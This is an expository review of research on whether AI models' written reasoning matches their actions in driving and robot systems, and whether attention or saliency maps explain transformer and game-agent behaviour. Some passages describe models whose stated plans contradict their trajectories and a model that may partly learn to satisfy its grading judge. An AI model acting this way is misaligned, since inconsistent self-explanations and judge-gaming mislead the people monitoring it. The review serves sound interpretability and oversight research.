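They also define faithfulness formally. Their model writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a decision z₃, and then outputs the action a. In a fully faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in the written plan, the trajectory would have to turn right, whatever the images showed. This is too strict a definition of faithful driving, because the road could affect the action only through a few words. A model that took its decision from the text but used the camera to locate the kerb would not count as faithful.

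Because interventions on the text are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues use five consistency checks instead. They compare the image with the description, the description with the justification, and the justification with the decision. They also compare the trajectory with both the decision and the justification. Each check R gives 1 or 0, and a text passes only if it passes all five:

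F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

They argue that every faithful model would pass perfect checks, but that passing doesn't prove a model is faithful. The second claim is clearly right, since a model with the parallel structure could also pass. The first claim assumes that the model uses words with their ordinary meanings. A model that turned right whenever it wrote "left" would fail the checks, even though it would be using its text to steer.

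### A critic for driving texts

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, to carry out the checks at scale. They trained it on judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. On new examples, Pinocchio's accuracy was 87%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

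The researchers then trained a driving model with a reward that combined trajectory error with Pinocchio's verdicts. They compared it with versions trained with other rewards, one of which came from a judge that compared the model's reasoning with reference reasoning. All versions learned from driving in the United States. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | Trajectory error | Trajectory fits decision | Trajectory fits justification | All five checks passed |
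|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Trajectory error only | 4.17 m | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Judge with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Trajectory error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward made the text match the driving better, but the trajectory error was slightly larger than with training on that error alone. Even with the reward, 39% of the texts failed at least one check. The failures tended to occur in the same texts. If the five checks failed independently at the measured rates, only about 34% of texts would pass all of them, but 61% did. An observer who finds one inconsistency in a text therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

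Gemini also judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Another version got its reward from swapping in other reasoning, which is closer to a causal test. It passed all five checks in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than with trajectory error alone. The swap reward may still have worked, because it is meant to make the action depend on the text, and the checks measure agreement instead.

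Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They had Gemini paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes, then judge whether each model's text and trajectory responded to them. For the model trained with Pinocchio, the trajectory responded in 31.8% of cases and the text in 18.2%. Both responded, with the text giving the hazard as the reason, in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5.

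The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes that is about five successes against three, which could easily be chance. For an observer, it is more useful to know that the trajectory often reacted to a hazard that the text didn't give as the reason. There were also failures in the other direction, such as a scene with a cyclist in which the model trained only on trajectory error wrote that it should slow down while its planned path sped up.

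### Correct plans and wrong movements

Robot arms often have a different problem, which is that they don't carry out a correct plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm's model to write all the steps of its task, the steps already completed and the next step. The arm then moves until the model outputs a marker that starts the next round of writing. On familiar tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the written plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movements. For instance, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese.

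Wu, Li and colleagues call the mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome the *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap*. This is a looser sense of "faithful", because it concerns only whether the plan comes true. If the text guides a robot's arm to a can of soup but the can slips, there is a gap even though the text caused the movement.

SEAL measures the gap between the written plan and the arm's movements with a reward that is 1 if the scene after a movement satisfies the written step, and 0 if it doesn't. It uses this reward to choose what the arm does. The model generates ten candidate movements for the next step, and a simulator predicts the result of each. GPT-4o then uses the plan, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image to classify the step as successful or not. The arm carries out the first candidate classified as successful.

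If each candidate succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is 97% for p = 0.3 but 18% for p = 0.02. Sampling therefore helps a lot when the arm can already do the step some of the time, but much less when it almost never can.

With SEAL, the arm completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of learned skills, SEAL beat the earlier methods by up to 15%. The hardest test changed the camera angle and background. The arm succeeded 45% of the time on that test, more than 17 percentage points ahead of the next best method.

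SEAL also makes the written plan affect what the arm does, even if the plan has no effect inside the network, because a different written step would let different candidates pass. This makes the plan a better guide for an observer, but SEAL will also enforce a wrong plan.

These results depend on an exact simulator, because the researchers tried out each candidate in copies of the simulated test environment. A real robot would need a learned world model, which could mispredict the result of a grasp. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when something blocks the view of the gripper.

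Without such a filter, a robot may depend on only some parts of its text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted the reasoning of another robot model, DeepThinkVLA, on LIBERO tasks. The part of the model that produces movements was sensitive to which objects the text referred to, but not to the order of the steps, spatial terms or the text's coherence. An observer could trust this robot's text about what it will pick up, but not about the order of its steps, which matters most in a long-horizon task.

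The same paper introduces TRUST, a system that uses the images and the unfinished text to predict whether the reasoning will be correct, and steers the rest of it if necessary. For a model like DeepThinkVLA, this would probably help most when the text names the wrong object, because correcting the order of the steps might not change the movements.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Another response to the weak link between text and action is to stop using text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 130 methods that give driving models intermediate reasoning. Text is still the most common form, but many newer models predict future images, mark out occupied space or compute with learned numbers.

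One reason is that words group things differently from actions. The words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, but a driver has to steer around both objects. Another reason is speed. OneVL, a model in the review, replaces written reasoning with six sets of learned numbers. It scored 88.84 on a planning test and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds.

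The robot model by Wu, Matsushima and Ota also uses a set of learned numbers as its plan, and goes further in this direction. They point out that a written step such as "finish the first subtask" covers many separate bursts of movement, so it hardly constrains the next burst. Their model generates its numbers in sequence, so later ones can build on earlier ones, and then uses the whole set for every burst. On two real robots, its average success rate on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5.

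The researchers also removed a shortcut that would have let each burst of movement bypass the shared numbers that serve as the plan. But the part that produces the movements still receives the images and the instruction, so it could ignore the plan for the same reason that other models ignore their text. Anyone can test whether a model ignores a text plan by writing in a different decision. This is harder with learned numbers, because a researcher can swap in the plan from another scene but can't easily write a new one or say in advance what it should make the robot do.

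An observer also loses a warning sign when learned numbers replace written text. If a car generates the text "slow down" but plans a path that speeds up, a simple program can detect the conflict before the car moves, even if the text had no influence on the path. Pinocchio's checks and SEAL's judge both need words to compare with the planned movement or its predicted result. Researchers would have to train a probe to get a similar warning from learned numbers. A probe can detect only what they decided in advance to look for, while a written explanation can mention something nobody anticipated, such as a fallen tree.

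## What does an attention map measure, and when does it explain anything?

An attention map needs no probe, because it shows numbers that a transformer computes anyway. A program can lay these numbers over a sentence, a maze or a camera image, and viewers may take the brightest parts as the reason for what the network did. Clinton and Lieck used an attention map to support their claim that the Planning Transformer's plans are interpretable, and *Coarse-to-Control* used one as evidence that a robot arm follows its plan. Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether attention maps can support such conclusions.

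### How a network computes attention

Every token in a transformer has a list of numbers, which each layer updates. To update token i, an attention layer multiplies these lists by learned matrices. This gives a *query* for token i, and a *key* and a *value* for every token j that it can draw on. The match between query and key determines how much weight token j gets, and the value is the information that token j passes on:

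score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

α(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₙ exp(score(i, n))

yᵢ = Σⱼ α(i, j) · vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The second line, the *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If token i can draw on two tokens with scores of 1.39 and 0, their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are about 0.8 and 0.2.

One set of these matrices makes up an attention *head*. A layer has several heads. It multiplies the output of each by another learned matrix, sums the results, and adds the total to the numbers token i already had. This last addition is called a *residual connection*. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection.

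### One network, many maps

An attention map shows the weights α for one head in one layer. The standard version of BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every text. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, produces 512. Anyone drawing a map has to pick one head or average several, and averaging can hide a pattern. If one head gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average gives each word 0.5.

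Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues show in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) how much the choice of layer matters. They trained transformers to translate German into English, matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, and compared the pairs with a set of correct ones. The error rate was 68.5% for an average layer and 29.8% for the best one. When the network had just received the word "a", the early layers attended most to the German "ein", while the later layers attended to "Schüler", the word needed to produce the next English word, "student". A reader who assumed that the weights always refer to the word about to be written would have had an error rate of 47.7% even with the best layer.

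### A large weight can carry little

Even the right map shows only the weights, and the output also depends on the values. Suppose the two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have values of 0.1 and 2.0. (Real values are lists of numbers.) The output is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48

Suppose an attention layer takes a weighted average of two tokens' values. A token with a quarter of the other's weight contributes five times as much to the output if its value is 20 times as large. If both values are 0.5, the output is 0.5 whatever the weights are, so the attention map can change completely without affecting the network's behaviour.

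Kobayashi and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the size of the value vector after the head's final matrix has been applied to it. In BERT, these sizes typically varied by 22% around their mean. Rarer words tended to have larger values, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and size, compared with only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A map of the weights therefore doesn't show that BERT gives common words small values. In the translation test, the new measure lowered the error rate of the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. This is useful evidence because the correct word pairs didn't come from the network.

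Size alone still leaves out direction, and two values that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's weighted value points the same way as the layer's output o:

c(j) = (o · αⱼvⱼ) / ‖o‖²

These contributions add up to 1 and can be negative. If the first token's value in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the output would be 0.32, and the contributions would be −0.25 and 1.25. An attention map would still show the first token as brighter, although that token now lowers the output.

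To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by different measures in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and checked how much worse the models predicted text. With a good ranking, predictions should get worse when the highest-ranked tokens are removed but not when the lowest-ranked are. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. But contribution weights measure a token's share of an attention layer's output, which later layers may not use.

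### Attention sinks

The weights have to add up to 1 even when none of the available tokens is useful to a head. Trained transformers usually put the surplus on an *attention sink*, a token that is always present, often the first one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even if it only marks the start of the text.

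Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered an attention sink while measuring how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a token 95 places back received on average 13% as much attention as one five places back, but at 100 places back the figure was 367%. They attribute the jump to their sampling, which had picked up the first token of the text at that distance, and they dropped the measurement.

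BERT's attention maps have a similar bright spot on a marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this marker's values tend to be small where its attention weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little to the attention output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports the same combination of high attention and small values for first tokens in general.

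A sink can still strongly affect the output. In the first example, the token with a weight of 0.8 contributes only 0.08. But removing it and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 raises the output from 0.48 to 2.0, because the large weight had limited the other token's contribution. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that language models use sinks in much this way, to keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also find that a sink's values point against those of other tokens and so actively suppress them. Heavy weight on a sink is therefore probably a sign that a head is adding little at that point.

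### Following information through the layers

After the first layer, each position in the network holds a mixture of information from several tokens. A large weight on the position of "key" in the fifth layer may therefore draw in information that came from "cabinets". Information also bypasses attention through the residual connections, which carry each token's own numbers forward.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose a correction called *attention rollout*. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix W, mixes in the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

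A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

I is the identity matrix, which stands for every token keeping its own information. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the product as a sum over all paths through the network, with the weights along each path multiplied together.

Suppose there are two tokens and two identical layers. The first token gives itself a weight of 0.2 and the second token 0.8, while the second token gives each of them 0.5. With the residual connection, the first token's weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the second token's 0.25 and 0.75. After two layers, the second token's share in the first position is

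0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54

The raw map of the last layer gives it 0.8.

A second method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. The table gives the average rank correlation for the maps from each layer.

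| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In this network, the raw maps of the middle layers are useless for judging which words matter, and both repairs help a lot. The result doesn't hold for every model. In a smaller version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, a similar comparison gave correlations between 0.08 and 0.14 for all three kinds of map.

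Rollout assumes that exactly half of the information passes through the residual connection, that the rest moves in proportion to the attention weights, and that the feed-forward networks change nothing important. It also ignores the value vectors, so it can treat the weight on a sink as information and carry it through the whole network. In models that read from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens, so these tokens collect more weight whatever their content. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and attention flow both need to be adjusted for this before they are applied to such models.

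### Two maps, one prediction

The debate about attention as explanation began with simpler networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these states, and the network bases its answer on the sum. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

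They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and the change in the output after deleting the word. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the data sets. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

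Next, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times without changing the hidden states. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). For one damning film review, the original map highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", but the predicted score is 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace argue that a map can't show why the network gave its answer if a completely different map would have led to the same answer.

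In some cases, shuffling the attention weights did change the prediction a lot. For example, it did so when the network had detected diabetes in a hospital record, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

The correlations are the weakest part of the argument. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five established explanation methods and found that they rarely agree with each other either. The average rank correlation was 0.27 among these methods and 0.17 between them and attention. For a transformer, the five methods agreed less with each other (0.11) than with attention rollout (0.17). A low correlation therefore can't show which method is wrong.

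### Removing the highlighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided this problem by testing the effect of the weights directly. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network put the text in a different category. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their main networks apply attention to whole sentences, usually fewer than twenty per text.

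In 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the data set, removing the most highly weighted sentence changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was true in 1% to 3% of cases, so the weights contain some information about importance. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision. This doesn't count against attention by itself, because a text about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

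A further test removed items one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), ranking by gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same pattern with their simpler network, so the mixing before the attention layer seems to cause much of attention's poor performance.

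Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why shuffling the weights can have so little effect. In these networks, the score behind the prediction is

Σᵢ αᵢ · (W·hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the hidden state of word i. The term in brackets is the score the network would give if all the attention were on that word. When Tutek and Šnajder computed it for each word of a film review, most words gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. The encoder had spread the verdict over all the hidden states, so this is close to the example with two equal values, in which the weights have no effect.

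They then trained networks with a penalty for hidden states that differ too much from the original words. On long film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary network's F1 score by 13.4 points, from 88.3. With the penalty, the score started only slightly lower, at 87.1, and fell by 43.3 points. The weights clearly had more influence on the second network's decisions. Whether they also picked out the right words is less certain, because few of these data sets have labels showing which words justify the answer.

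### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no trained network produced Jain and Wallace's alternative maps. Training shapes the attention weights together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace's search could set the weights freely for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so such a search would very likely find other weights that give a similar output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second map doesn't make the first false.

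"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests, one of which is to train the network with equal attention weights for all words. On two news data sets this hardly lowered the F1 score (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so attention was unnecessary there and its weights can't explain much. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test trains a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The training minimises

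(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention)

and a larger λ pushes the maps further apart. Such networks do exist. On four data sets, their predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the distance between the maps was 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale that ends at 0.69. The maps that Jain and Wallace had found were more extreme, but the basic point survives the stricter test.

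Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the alternative maps are equally good by giving the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
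| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the alternative weights made it worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. This shows that the original weights usually pick out informative words, but not that the original network's answer depended on them. By the time a network gives "waste" a large weight, its encoder can already have put information about the verdict into every word's representation.

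The two sides largely disagree about what an explanation is for. A map can be a plausible account of which words matter for the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept human judgement as the test of that. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of what produced the answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also advise caution about faithfulness. In a summary for AIhub, they write that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task. The shuffling and removal tests are more relevant than the uniqueness of the map to an observer who wants to know what would change the network's behaviour.

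### Does the highlighted item help or hurt?

Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't show whether a bright item supports the network's answer or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often this misleads a reader. They took the item that an explanation ranks highest, removed it, and measured the change in the network's confidence in its original answer:

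ΔC = confidence with the item − confidence without it

Liu and colleagues count a violation if the explanation marks the item as supporting the answer but ΔC is negative, because the explanation then has the direction of the item's effect wrong. They tested nine explanation methods on nine data sets, with three ways of removing an item.

The most successful fix was to multiply each weight by its gradient, α · ∂y/∂α, where y is the network's score for its answer. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradients are the values 0.1 and 2.0, so the products are the true contributions of 0.08 and 0.40. In a deep network, the gradient also reflects what the later layers do with the information, and it can be negative. The table shows how often the top-ranked item had the wrong direction.

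| Ranking | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

If random items helped and hurt equally often, picking one blindly would give 50%, so 40% is a poor result. The sign and the size of the gradient each help, but neither is enough alone. Weighting attention by the size of the values did about as badly as raw attention, because sizes, like attention weights, are never negative. Violations became more common as the networks got deeper.

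These figures concern only the top-ranked item, and a network may react oddly to a text or picture with a piece missing. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes. If each of five sentences is enough to show that a text is about sport, a small change to any one of them may barely affect the output, and all five will then seem unimportant.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores for each attention head, removes negative contributions and traces the rest through the layers. This produces a separate map for each possible answer, so an observer can ask what supported "cat" and what supported "dog" in the same picture. A raw attention map is the same for both. Because the method removes negative contributions, its maps don't show evidence against an answer.

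### Large language models

Dangal and Shakya intervened directly on attention in language models that generate text. They added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which earlier work had suggested help a model keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Results in OPT-1.3B were mixed, with almost no net effect. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without determining it.

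That conclusion is reasonable for averages, but the intervention was crude because it applied the same bonus to every head in every layer. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, and their largest model had about three billion parameters. Individual heads can matter much more. For example, one head in the chess network Leela carries information about the third move, and five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme. Researchers found these heads by changing hidden activity and measuring the result. A map of those heads is a good explanation because of these experiments, and nobody could have picked it out from hundreds of other maps by looking.

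Newer attribution methods for language models rely less on raw attention. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which heads and feed-forward layers a model needs for a task, but an observer would still have to find out what those parts do. The method scored higher than four gradient-based methods in ten comparisons.

Models that reason before answering create another mixing problem, because the prompt can influence the answer through the text the model writes in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through this text as well as directly from the prompt, much as rollout does across layers. To test the method, the researchers deleted the sentences it ranked highest and measured how much less likely the original output became. With two eight-billion-parameter models, the graphs did better than direct attribution in all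 40 tests, by 11% on average. They improved results for five different basic attribution methods, which suggests that indirect influence is a problem for all of them.

Sinks also occur in models that take images as input. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that found them on image patches with little information. Some were inherited from the part of the model that processes the image, and others formed in the language layers. The paper also cites recent evidence that a sink can hold information about the whole scene. A robot's attention map may therefore highlight a patch of empty wall for reasons unrelated to the wall.

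## What have tests of attention maps in agents found?

The Planning Transformer predicts ten waypoints before it steers the ant through a maze. It has only three layers with two attention heads each, so its attention maps are much easier to survey than a language model's. Clinton and Lieck show one map, from halfway through a single run in the medium maze, in which the first layer highlights the middle of the plan and the second layer highlights the end. They suggest that the agent may have learned to use the middle of the plan as an immediate target and the end to stay headed for the goal.

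### Reading one snapshot

The planning tokens occupy columns 5 to 15 of the map, but Clinton and Lieck put the middle of the plan in columns 4 and 5 and its end in columns 9 and 10. These numbers fit only if Clinton and Lieck are counting from the start of the plan. Counted across the whole map, column 4 would be just before the plan, column 5 would be at its start, and columns 9 and 10 would be near its middle. The map would then suggest a different account of what the two layers do.

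In AntMaze, the plan's waypoints lie closer together near the start, so the fifth of ten is well short of halfway along the route. This fits the idea that the middle waypoint serves as a nearby target for the ant.

But the map would look the same if the first layer always favoured those positions, whatever waypoints they held. A researcher could test this by blocking the first layer's attention to the fifth planning token and checking whether the ant's next action changes more than when, say, the eighth is blocked. Another test would move only the fifth waypoint to the left. If the ant is using it as an immediate target, it should turn left. Moving the last waypoint would be harder to interpret, because the goal token contains nearly the same information. Either test would need many runs, including failed ones, as would showing that the pattern in the snapshot is typical. Clinton and Lieck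 report no such tests, and their comparison of runs with and without plans doesn't show what any single waypoint contributes.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Researchers had drawn conclusions like this from *saliency maps* of game-playing agents for years. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network's output, and an attention map is one kind. Other kinds are made by using gradients, or by blurring or covering part of the input and measuring how the output changes.

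In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how reinforcement learning researchers used these maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 relied on attention maps, and none of those came with an experiment. Some claims were also hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not made this mistake.

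Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state rather than the pixels. Blurring or covering pixels can produce pictures that the game would never show, and a network may react oddly to those.

In Breakout, the ball knocks out bricks, and a gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets it reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. One experiment tested this by moving the bricks sideways, since the highlight should follow the tunnel if the explanation is right. The highlight became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.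 The experiment only compared saliency maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at tunnels that were not highlighted on its map.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map was useful as a hint that the agent depended on the score display, which few people would have guessed, but the brightness of the highlight did not show which changes would do harm.

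Their third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies in order to avoid them. On the maps, enemies seemed to the researchers to light up as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between each of the five enemies' closeness and the attention it received were weak, with some positive and others negative. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all close to zero.

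Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. They tested one type of agent in two games, using maps made from gradients, blurring and covered objects, not attention weights. The advice to test an explanation by changing the game also applies to attention maps.

### Following the maps through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) followed this advice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the inspection of single frames with measurements over many agents. They use "attention" to mean the share of the network's output attributed to each pixel, not a transformer's attention weights. They mainly calculated these shares by tracing the output back through the network's layers. They then added up the shares of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball, and averaged the totals over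 the same 50 pictures throughout training. Because the pictures never change, any change in the average must come from the network.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents shifted their attention towards the ball and the paddle before their scores improved much. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN later shifted it back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of the total. For agents trained with A2C and PPO, the bricks' share stayed at about 20%.

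This difference suggests that recolouring the bricks should harm the first group more, and it did. The researchers measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning that they lost almost all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other kinds of saliency map also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

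This is much better evidence than a striking frame, and it revealed a weakness that was not visible in the ordinary scores, where QR-DQN did about as well as A2C and PPO. But there were only four algorithms, in two groups that also differ in how they learn, so the result supports a comparison between the groups but not a forecast for any single agent.

Beylier and colleagues tested agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing. The agents kept giving that ball some attention weight. The researchers then ran 100 trials per agent in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. Agents mostly played the ball with more attention weight, but those trained with the worthless ball still went for it sometimes.

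A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, and its network relied more on the arm's own position sensors than on vision. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres, and these agents gave the buttons more weight. But the new agents had hardly learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would test memorisation more directly.

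### Blocking attention in robot models

Robot models built on transformers have real attention weights, and a researcher can block some of them while the robot works. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped the action tokens in π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older open robot model, from attending to either the text or the images while the model generated its movements. The table shows the success rates on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 200 runs for each figure.

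| Model | Blocked | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

π0.5 clearly needs direct access to the images. OpenVLA can sometimes manage without it, probably because its text tokens come after the images and have already absorbed some of what the images contain.

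When the researchers blocked only the words of the instruction, π0.5's success rate fell by 1.3 points on average, compared with almost 14 points when they blocked all the text tokens. Most of the larger loss must come from blocking the markers before and after the instruction, or from blocking all the text at once, so the rows for text don't measure only how much the models rely on the instruction.

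Shi and colleagues also measured where the attention of the action tokens fell in the images. In OpenVLA, the brightest patch was on the robot or an object relevant to the task in 96% of cases, compared with 63% in π0.5. Judging by the brightest patch, an observer would conclude that OpenVLA's movements depend more on what its camera shows, but the blocking experiment suggests the opposite. The total share of attention on the same regions was slightly higher in π0.5 (63%, compared with 59%), which agrees with the experiment. However, with two models and several ways to summarise a map, it is easy to find a summary that matches the experiment once the result is known.

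The maps also changed as a task progressed. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot, matching the order of the instruction. A robot that has learned a fixed routine for a familiar scene would produce the same shift. When the researchers replaced an object in the instruction with another, the robot often stuck to the original task. In one case, changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, while some other edits had little effect.

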